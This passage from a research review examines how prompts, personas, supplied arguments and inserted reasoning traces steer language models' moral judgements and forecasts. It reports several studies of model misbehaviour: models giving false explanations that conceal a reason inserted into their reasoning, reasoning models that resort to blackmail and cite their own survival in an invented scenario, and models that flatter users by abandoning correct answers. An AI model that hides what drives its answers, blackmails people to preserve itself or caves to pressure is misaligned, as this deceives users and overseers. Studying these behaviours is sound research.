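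Where the role is stated also matters. In tests of six commercial models, *Position is Power* (2025) reports more bias in how the models described demographic groups when the demographic information was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The measure was negative sentiment, so this is evidence about the models' tone rather than their judgements.

### Behaviour on request

Models in these experiments take on a role because they are told to, so the shifts are weak evidence of the opinions a model gives by default. The ability to answer as an authoritarian on request is also useful, for example to a novelist. *Political Ideology Shifts* presents its labels as a stress test, not as realistic use.

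This is right about default opinions, which can only be measured without assigning a role. It is less persuasive when the model does something nobody requested, such as moving right under a left-wing label or misstating what older people think. Roles can also affect unrelated work. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, political roles lowered models' accuracy by an average of 9 to 12 points when they judged whether a text was positive or negative about its topic. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles all lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so most of the drop probably came from having a political role at all, though the task had only 30 topics. When an operator hides the role in a system prompt, a user may also mistake the requested opinion for the model's default one.

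### Personality traits

In a prompt-steerability benchmark published in 2024, Miehling and colleagues put a few principles in a model's system prompt and then asked whether it would make a certain statement. For conscientiousness, a principle might be that it's important to do a thorough job, and the test statement might describe a haphazard approach to tasks. They covered 32 such dimensions, including political views and ethical outlooks, and tried to steer the model both towards and away from each one.

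A model's *profile* on a dimension is the distribution of its scores, where 0 means it never gives the answer that fits the trait and 1 means it always does. Let p be the profile without principles, p⁺ the profile after principles that favour the trait, and max⁺ and max⁻ the profiles of a model that always answers one way or the other. The steerability index towards the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, max⁺) − W(p⁺, max⁺)] / W(max⁺, max⁻)

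W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is roughly how far the average score moves in the intended direction, as a fraction of the whole scale. A matching index measures steering away from the trait.

With one principle, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. Phi-3 mini moved by 0.10 and 0.31, while Granite 13B moved about equally in both directions (0.12 and 0.15). Adding principles usually increased the effect, but it levelled off sooner in the more capable models, presumably because they could already tell from one statement what was wanted.

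Part of the imbalance comes from the starting point. Suppose a model scores 0.75 on agreeableness without principles, 0.95 after an agreeable one and 0.15 after a disagreeable one. Its indices are about 0.20 and 0.60, although both shifts cover 80% of the available distance. An operator who wants a blunter assistant will still see a bigger change than one who wants a kinder assistant, but this doesn't show that the model is harder to steer towards kindness.

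The test statements are also closely related to the principles, so a model can do well just by recognizing that "thorough" and "haphazard" are opposites. The open replies also show a change of voice. Given a principle about ignoring other people's needs, Llama 3 8B wrote that it loved to stir things up and argued for fun. The principle mentioned neither, so the model had turned mild selfishness into a caricature. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not study it.

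Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separate the effect of a role from random variation. They gave 15 models 100 character descriptions and had them answer 30 moral questions as each character, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Robustness* is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. *Susceptibility* is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings on a question, averaged over the questions.

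Robustness differed about 33-fold between models, from 3.3 in Grok 4 and two others to 108 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while susceptibility differed 1.6-fold, from 0.66 to 1.04. The difference in robustness is small in rating points. At a low temperature setting, repeated ratings typically vary by 0.3 points at a robustness of 3.3 and by 0.01 points at 108. In every model, changing the character moved the ratings at least twice as much as asking again did. The models had to begin their answers with a number, so the result doesn't depend on how the characters talked.

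Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility, because robustness differs mainly by developer and susceptibility does not. This inference is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying either kind of training.

### Moral theories

An instruction can also name a moral theory. *Utilitarianism* judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and *deontology* judges them by duties and rules. As *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) explains, a deontologist holds that lying is wrong in itself, while a utilitarian approves of a lie that prevents harm. A model should therefore give opposite answers about the doctor who wants to spare a patient distress, depending on which theory it is told to use.

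*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a typical system prompt, which begins "You are a scholar of moral philosophy specializing in" and then names one of five theories. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves theory names out of its prompts because a model might match "utilitarian" with "maximize welfare" without considering the case.

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether a prompt can mix the two theories in set proportions. The paper's main method edits a model's internal activity, and for comparison it tried a prompt that stated the weights, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. It tested Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The table shows how utilitarian the answers were with the prompt alone.

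| Utilitarian weight in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 99% | 100% |
| 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 60% | 76% | 99% |
| 50% | 37% | 89% |
| 40% | 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 3% | 44% |
| 20% | 0% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without any weights, the figures were 62% for Llama and 81% for Vicuna. Changing the weights in the prompt tended to shift the answers abruptly, especially in Llama, which went from mostly utilitarian to almost entirely deontological as the weight fell from 60% to 40%. Editing Llama's internal activity kept it within 5 points of every target.

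However, these percentages measure only the model's choice of words. Yuan and colleagues took answers that had begun "From a" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be "utilitarian" or "deontological". Since the prompt contained both names with a number beside each, a model could score 100% by picking the name with the larger number. The table doesn't show whether the model then blamed a different person, and many quarrels on Reddit would get the same verdict from both theories anyway.

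Some evidence suggests that such instructions affect the content of replies. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), the researchers checked their GPT-4o chatbots before letting them talk to people and found that the replies followed the assigned principles. But longer instructions don't necessarily add anything. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to be a thoughtful, empathetic group member who trusts its own ethical judgement. Also asking the model to monitor its own reasoning did not change its processing.

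### Reward models hardly respond

Reward models, which score answers during training, are much harder to steer with a role. Yang tested seven of them with three kinds of added text: a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the answer filled in. The texts covered 180 demographic groups and were meant to move the scores towards the answers that members of each group gave in real surveys. In most cases the models matched the groups better without the added text.

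The paper reports almost no statistically significant effects, but also overall effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15 with p-values below 0.001. Both can be true if the differences are real but tiny, because a test that pools many comparisons can detect very small effects. The effects may be small because reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked, and few of those pairs may include a role that reverses the ranking. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models could behave differently.

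### Keeping the role

Models don't keep to an assigned political role equally well on every topic. Fu and colleagues found that differences between individual items explained 58 to 66% of the variation in scores, far more than the assigned role did. A model assigned a conservative role therefore leans right on average but not on every question.

A role may also fade over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model drifted from its instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt got less attention as the conversation grew. The model was Llama 2 70B talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The default assistant role drifts too, and Lu and colleagues found this most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, where ethical questions are likely to come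 up.

Newer results are more encouraging about whether roles last. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories. With an explicit persona, scores for the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, typically with no decline over the story. The personas also changed what characters did. In one story, the character investigated and confronted people, whereas the same model without the persona waited or approached cautiously. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded characters that failed a check on whether the persona was present. The share excluded ranged from 17% with GPT to 34% with Qwen.

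The evidence on political roles in long conversations is indirect. Fu and colleagues collected only single replies, but they suspect that a user could move a model further over several turns. Whether the role stays in the system prompt probably matters too. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) was motivated by an incident in which an agent lost its system-level persona while the earlier conversation remained in its prompt. The agent could still read about the persona there, but whether it kept speaking as that character depended on what happened next in the conversation.

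## Experiments with assigned reasoning

Assigned reasoning gives the model a specific argument, whereas an instruction to reason as a utilitarian names a theory and leaves the model to work out what follows. The experiments in this section test whether giving the model an argument shifts its answers more than giving it only the conclusion.

Suppose a doctor is considering lying to spare a patient distress. A user or another model could argue for the lie. A demonstration could include such an argument as the rationale for its answer. The prompt could claim that the model has already approved of the lie and ask it to explain why. The experimenter could also write the argument into the model's *reasoning trace*, its written chain of thought, and let the model continue from there.

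### Arguments from one opponent and from three

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) put 78 moral dilemmas to eight models, the oldest from 2024. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). The researchers then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, one to six steps away.

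In six of the models, an argument for a position one or two steps away moved the average answer 31 to 50% of the distance, while an argument for a position four or more steps away moved it 7 to 24%. Of the other two, Qwen-2.5 7B moved about 40% of the distance in both cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded more to distant positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a position four or more steps away, although its average answer still moved towards it. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how persuasive a model judge rated the arguments, so weak arguments don't seem to explain it.

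Wang and Koch conclude that models resist views far from their own. GPT-4o did move less in absolute terms when the argument was for a more distant view. But Qwen-3.7-Max covered 50% of a two-step gap and 21% of gaps averaging nearly five steps, which is about one step in both cases. That looks less like resistance to distant views than like a tendency to move roughly the same amount however distant the view is.

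Another test added group pressure. A model gave its judgement, read arguments from three copies of itself that the researchers had told to defend particular positions, and then judged again. In the two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, confidence in the first answer fell steadily as more copies opposed it. Phi-4's probability of repeating that answer rose by 0.25 when all three agreed and fell by 0.36 when all three disagreed.

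The other five models (Claude was left out because of the cost) became more confident even when two of the three copies disagreed with them. GPT-4o gained 0.27 when only one copy agreed with it and 0.13 when all three did. When all three disagreed, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini still gained confidence, while GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max lost a little. GPT-5.4 lost 0.38, slightly more than Phi-4, so more capable models don't always resist unanimous opposition better.

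Neither test separates the effect of the reasons from the effect of the conclusion, because every argument came with a position. Other evidence suggests that reasons are often unnecessary for changing a model's answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), models chose the better of two chatbot replies, then a user who correctly recalled their choice pressed them to change it, offering almost nothing that could count as an argument. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, though the questions were mostly not moral ones and many of the choices were presumably close.

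### Demonstrations that give reasons

A demonstration with a rationale shows the model how to reach an answer as well as which answer to give. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared such demonstrations with other prompts on several moral datasets. On a dataset of longer dilemmas with several possible verdicts, Claude and Gemini did best with examples that included brief rationales. GPT-4.1 was most accurate with an assigned role, and DeepSeek did best with plain examples or a prompt that broke the problem down into principles.

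The benchmark scored how well the verdicts matched the dataset's labels, and its examples came from the same source as the test questions. It therefore shows that rationales can help some models learn a dataset's standards. Whether a rationale for a slanted verdict would push a model further than the verdict alone is a different question, and the experiments on slanted demonstrations described earlier mostly used bare answers. (Those had more influence on models that reasoned first, so the models may have been supplying the missing rationale themselves.)

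In-context examples can also affect behaviour other than the verdicts they illustrate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, randomly chosen examples made a model accept the user's framing of a personal problem in 81.4% of posts, far more often than it did without examples. Randomly chosen examples also led it to call 103 of 587 moral questions irresolvable, although there is a consensus on these questions. With examples chosen to target the problem, it accepted the user's framing less often and called only 32 questions irresolvable.

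### An earlier answer the model never gave

Wang and Koch also tested giving the model a conclusion without an argument. They picked a position that the model had not favoured and told it that this had been its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. In another version, they asked the model to consider the position when answering. The table shows how often the model then rated that position as more likely than its original answer.

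| Model | "Its own" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | Asked to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

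Three of the older models nearly always went along with an answer falsely attributed to them. The newer ones mostly didn't, which Wang and Koch link to efforts to make models less eager to please. GPT-5.4 ignored the false attribution in most cases, but it adopted the same position 85% of the time when asked to consider it without being given a reason (last column), probably because it took the request as an instruction.

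Presenting an answer as the model's own seems to have an effect separate from the answer's content. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer shown as its own, and that the tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Wang and Koch trace their effect to the word "your", which was enough by itself for Qwen-3.7-Max. GPT-4o needed the whole phrase "Note that your previous answer was", and its rate fell from 81% to 24% with only "your".

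The researchers then argued for the model's original answer. Of the responses that had switched to the planted position, 26% kept it in GPT-4o, 47% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% in Qwen-2.5. Wang and Koch compare this to people defending a commitment. However, the prompt repeated the false claim alongside the counterargument, so the original influence was still present. Claude's 47% is also based on only the small minority of cases in which it had switched.

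Unlike the experiments above, Wu's main experiment asked the model to justify the false answer. After a model had chosen one of two replies, the user calmly thanked it for choosing the other and asked what made that one stronger. People often fail to notice this kind of swap and explain a choice they never made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. Wu's 50 human participants missed 91% of the swaps.

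The models did better, with nine of fifteen accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 accepted the claim and praised the reply it had just called unhelpful and repetitive. Models accepted the claim more often when their original preference had been weak.

The models' first answers normally included their reasons. When Wu had them give only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although the paper's summary presents the surge as general. Six models almost always caught the error with or without written reasons. The affected models apparently used their written reasons as a record to check the user's claim against.

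### An expert's argument in place of the model's own

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with criteria for judging how well a model reasons about them. It contains the most direct test of assigned reasoning on moral questions. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, experts in moral philosophy wrote a roughly 500-word argument for each action. The researchers first recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for the same action and, separately, with one for the other action.

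| Model | Choice changed after an expert argument that agreed | Choice changed after an expert argument that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

These figures are averages over five trials. The agreeing arguments serve as a control. They rarely changed the choice, so nearly all of the effect must come from the direction of the argument rather than from swapping in someone else's text. With only 30 dilemmas, though, 81% means about 24 changed choices, and another set of dilemmas could easily give a figure ten points higher or lower. There is also some doubt about the middle row, because the paper's description of the experiment lists a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters instead of GPT-5-mini, whose full reasoning OpenAI doesn't make public.

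*MOREBENCH* concludes that models' reasoning on moral questions is likely *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produces the answer, but the experiment does not support a claim that strong.

Each expert had argued for one action, so a model could answer by picking whichever action the text favoured. Separating the effect of the reasons from that of the conclusion would take at least two more conditions, one with a trace that states a conclusion without arguing for it and one with a trace that argues for one action but concludes in favour of the other.

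### Reasons that models follow but don't report

Research on unacknowledged influences goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts changed models' answers while the written reasoning never mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues instead put a reason into the trace itself and tested whether the model would acknowledge being influenced by it.

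The researchers asked the model 50 non-moral questions. Each asked for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and one item, such as Einstein, nearly always appeared in the answer. The inserted snippet gave a reason to leave that item out. "Extreme" snippets appealed to hatred of humans, while "plausible" ones gave a milder reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

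| Model | Item listed: no snippet | Item listed: extreme | Item listed: plausible | Reason acknowledged: extreme | Reason acknowledged: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The snippets clearly changed the answers, but on average the models failed to acknowledge the extreme snippets in 92% of follow-ups. Instead they gave respectable explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

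The 92% is partly a result of how Hao and colleagues counted. A reply counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer admissions didn't qualify. The follow-ups also seem to cover every trial with a snippet, including those where the model had kept the item on the list and had no omission to explain. Including those trials matters most for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible snippets. If all its acknowledgements came from trials where it had dropped the item, it acknowledged the reason in about 63% of those, not 35%. The same correction raises its figure for extreme snippets only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding still holds.

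Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. In Qwen3-8B, they found that internal activity during the false explanations correlated with patterns associated with sycophancy (up to 0.56) and, less strongly, with dishonesty. Those are the highest values among the 50 questions, and a correlation can't establish that the model was hiding something.

A less dramatic explanation is that a model asked to account for its answer writes new text, and its training favours acceptable reasons over hateful ones. This would explain why Qwen3-235B acknowledged 71% of the plausible reasons and only 18% of the extreme ones. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told models to choose secretly among ten options, and showed that no particular choice existed until they had to reveal one. Any reason a model gave for its choice would therefore have been made up afterwards,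 since there was no earlier decision to report.

The location of an influence also affects how the model describes it. In a small case study by Hao and colleagues, a model attributed a snippet to the user when it appeared in the user's message, and treated the same snippet as its own decision only when it appeared in the reasoning trace. This fits the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, where the models' reasoning usually mentioned an ordinary cue in the prompt, although GPT-5.2 often denied afterwards that the cue had mattered.

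### Whether a model's own reasoning has the same force

The trace experiments show that a model will follow an argument someone has put in its trace, but they don't show that reasoning normally drives its moral verdicts. The model's own reasoning might have much less effect, for example if the model usually uses it to defend a verdict it would have given anyway.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five recent models for verdicts on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning changed 1% of the verdicts in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% in GPT-5.5, 8% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% in Qwen3.5. Some of those changes were probably chance, since verdicts also varied a little when Madur repeated a question in the same mode. The models more often changed the moral theory they cited, in 9 to 19% of scenarios.

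This is far from the 81 to 92% in *MOREBENCH*, but the tests differ in more than who wrote the reasoning. All five models already agreed on 79 of Madur's scenarios, which left little for reasoning to change. Claude also used an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning, perhaps two sentences. A model's own reasoning will usually support the verdict it already leans towards, so it could have a strong effect without reversing that verdict.

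In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared supplied and self-generated reasoning more directly. They studied four reasoning models in an invented scenario where a model may resort to blackmail. At chosen points in the reasoning trace, they inserted a sentence expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. The handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan nearly as often as the self-generated ones (65% against 67%), but the model tended to ignore or overwrite them later.

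This seems to contradict *MOREBENCH*, where models nearly always followed the supplied text. The most likely reason is that *MOREBENCH* replaced the entire trace with a finished argument, while Macar and colleagues added one sentence and let the model keep reasoning. Hao and colleagues' models also kept reasoning and still complied, but the inserted snippets named the exact item to leave out, and dropping a name from a list is a small change.

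Macar and colleagues also found that removing statements about self-preservation from a reasoning trace, such as that the model's survival came first, barely changed the blackmail rate, while removing sentences that set out a plan changed it more. But a model's reasoning can pass on the effect of a misleading hint. When the researchers gave reasoning shaped by such a hint to a model that had never seen the hint, the model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer as it received more of the text. That experiment used 40 factual questions chosen because the hint worked on them.

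Models may make some decisions before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new decision. However, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no similar early signs of the final answer in a small reasoning model taking a multiple-choice test.

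*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that open models from several families became more honest on moral questions when they reasoned first. In these questions, honesty meant giving something up, such as losing a raise by giving a colleague credit. To test whether the arguments in the reasoning caused the change, the researchers cut off a set of reasoning traces before they revealed the decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict it. Gemini correctly identified 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which the paper describes as no better than chance.

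The traces were more informative than this suggests. Half ended in deception and half in honesty, so Gemini was right about 75% of the time overall, and about 95% of the time when it predicted deception. In many cases the reasoning was a good guide to the final answer, but in others it read like a balanced list of pros and cons and gave no indication of the outcome. The paper's explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to move the model back towards honesty.

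*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether the subject of a model's reasoning matters, using Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3, whose actions sometimes departed from their own moral judgement. Reasoning about what was at stake brought their actions closer to that judgement than a non-moral task of the same length did. For OLMo-3, however, merely naming the relevant moral norm achieved about a third of the improvement, and 92% of its reasoning attempts ran out of space before finishing.

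## Predictions and factual answers compared with moral ones

A model has good reason to ignore a user who says that experts consider Sydney the capital of Australia. If the user instead cites an expert's opinion on whether a doctor may lie to a patient, it is less clear what the model could check that opinion against. Factual answers might therefore be harder to change than moral ones, or at least harder to change in the wrong direction.

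### Endorsements for right and wrong answers

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested this on nine models from 2024 and 2025. It used 1,000 factual questions from two standard benchmarks, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic subjects), and 2,000 moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, which labels one answer to each question as correct. Every question had two options.

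The cue was a note that endorsed one option without giving reasons. Some notes cited experts and others cited a majority, and each kind came in three strengths. In the strongest expert note, "award-winning authorities and leading experts" held that the option was the only correct answer. Half the notes favoured the benchmark's answer and half the other one. With three system prompts, this made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in total.

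Kim and Flanigan define two rates. The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the note favours the wrong option. The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note favours the right one. Compliance asymmetry is their ratio:

A = BCR / HCR

GPT-4o abandoned 6.4% of its correct factual answers and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones, so its A was about 3.3. An A of 1 means that endorsements change right and wrong answers equally often. The table gives the results for the strong notes.

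| Model | Factual accuracy without a note | Factual A | Moral accuracy without a note | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 |
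| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 |
| Average | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to the direction of social pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. The evidence for the factual half of this claim is uneven, since A was below 1 in three of the nine models, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral account for most of the high average. The difference between the factual and moral ratios is barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

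### An answer key no better than a coin

The problem with the moral half is more serious, because the models averaged 50.3% on it and random guessing between two balanced options gets 50%. The benchmark's labels therefore had almost no connection to the models' answers.

Both rates measure how often a model drops its first answer when a note endorses the other option. The label only determines whether the change counts as harmful or beneficial. Suppose a model drops 37 of its 100 first answers under pressure, and a coin toss decides which of the 100 were "correct". The model will have dropped about 37% of both the correct and the wrong answers, so A will be close to 1, however good its moral judgement is. The factual results partly fit this explanation. The two Llama models with the lowest factual accuracy also had a factual A close to 1, but the Qwen models show that higher accuracy doesn't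 guarantee a high A.

The paper's appendix describes how Kim and Flanigan rewrote the items as two-option questions and balanced the position of the correct answer, but it doesn't explain the low accuracy. The benchmark's difficulty probably isn't the reason. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), the older GPT-4 got 96% of the justice items and 92.5% of the deontology items right. On short everyday stories it scored 95% or 78%, depending on how the question was worded. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports similar figures for GPT-4, with at least 96% on short stories and about 80% on long ones. GPT-4o scored 94.3% on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a similar dataset in Japanese, but only 48.6% in Kim and Flanigan's test. The rewriting could have introduced an error, for example if the labels didn't follow the options when their order changed, or the new format could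 have left out context the models needed, but both explanations are guesses.

In the first of two checks that might support the finding, Kim and Flanigan looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability above 90%, which they could measure for seven models. The models changed 41.2% of these answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. This is some evidence that confident moral answers are easier to change. However, Kim and Flanigan report only harmful compliance for this check, so it can't show whether the models respond to the direction of the pressure. The comparison is also uneven, because selecting correct answers picks out the well-founded ones on factual questions but roughly a random half on moral ones.

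The second check kept only the questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. The moral A was 0.94 and the factual A was 1.77. This filter doesn't correct the labels, however. Based on the number of answers in each group, the moral labels matched the models' answers only 51% of the time even in this subset, compared with 78% for the factual labels. A random answer key would also produce an A near 1. Since most models agree on these questions, the mismatch is more likely to come from errors in the moral labels than from errors by the models.

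The data can still show how easily each kind of answer moves, because measuring this doesn't require labels. Combining the two rates in proportion to each model's accuracy gives the share of all its first answers that the model dropped when a strong note favoured the other option. This share averaged 34% for factual questions and 37% for moral ones. Six models were clearly easier to move on moral questions, including GPT-4o (14% against 9% on factual ones), and Llama 3.1 70B moved about equally on both. Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, were easier to move on factual questions, and the 1B model dropped 69% of its factual answers but only 12% of its moral ones. The differences between models were much larger than the average difference between the two kinds of question.

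The effect of reasoning doesn't depend on the labels either. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to reason for a sentence or two first, both rates on moral questions rose from about 37% to 51%, and harmful compliance on factual questions rose from 31.8% to 47.4%. In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning weakened most one-line appeals in moral triage. The results may differ because Kim and Flanigan's notes call an option correct, so a model that reasons may treat them as information about the answer.

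Other work gives more reason to doubt that models are good at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels can pull open models towards an answer whether or not it is correct. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that how often models conform to a wrong majority depends on how solvable the task is, so part of any gap between factual and moral questions may come from differences in difficulty.

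### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcomes are known, the most common measure for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 70% chance that a patient will seek a second opinion scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if she does and 0.7² = 0.49 if she doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If the patient's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% has one of 0.25.

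A prompt can change a forecast without improving it. Suppose a prompt raises the forecast that a patient will seek a second opinion from 70% to 90%. If she does, the Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.09 to 0.01. If she doesn't, it worsens from 0.49 to 0.81. It takes many resolved questions to tell whether such a prompt helps. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that a low score alone does not show how much a model knows about individual questions. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, a model that always answers 5% scores below 0.05.

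Forecasts also vary without any steering. A 30% chance that a bill will pass implies a 70% chance that it won't, but in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the raw forecasts for a question and its negation didn't always add up to 100%. This inconsistency fell by 72% when the correction method used ten independent runs of the same question, which suggests that much of it was random.

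### Prompts for better forecasts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability. Some told the model to start from how often similar events happen. Others gave it the role of a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) or made emotional appeals. The study used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 yes-or-no questions with outcomes in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

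With the plain request, forecasts were on average 13.4 points away from 50%. The superforecaster role increased this distance to 17.1 points but improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by only 0.001. The prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning moved forecasts furthest from 50%, to 19.9 points, and worsened the score by 0.030. Only one other prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it also made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found small gains for three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events occur.

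In a second round, Schoenegger and colleagues tested longer prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis, and one written by superforecasters made it worse. On the same questions, the average forecast was 50% with that prompt and 38.4% with a prompt about past frequencies.

The models had little forecasting skill for a prompt to improve. Their scores of about 0.21 to 0.23 were not much better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, and some questions were close to coin tosses, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. The prompts also didn't argue for yes or no. The study is therefore good evidence that rewording a request seldom makes these models better forecasters, but we can learn little from it about how easily someone could slant their forecasts.

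The same limit applies to a large test of personas. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each of 2,368 economic experts. Adding a persona changed the average error by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). The forecasts also hardly varied between personas. For the next year's inflation, the middle half of the human experts' forecasts typically spanned 0.3 percentage points, while the middle half of the personas' forecasts were identical.

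However, Iadisernia and Camassa had excluded personas with an evident opinion, such as optimism about growth, which are the ones most likely to change a forecast. Every prompt also contained the bank's latest press release and current economic figures, so all the personas started from the same information. Their paper cites earlier work by Ali Zarifhonarvar in which personas with political views did produce partisan differences in expected inflation. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found that practical personas, such as an HR manager, made more accurate labour-market forecasts than speculative ones.

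Adding relevant documents to a prompt doesn't reliably make a model's predictions more accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, for instance when a model gave too much weight to a rumour.

### Opinions and stakes in the question

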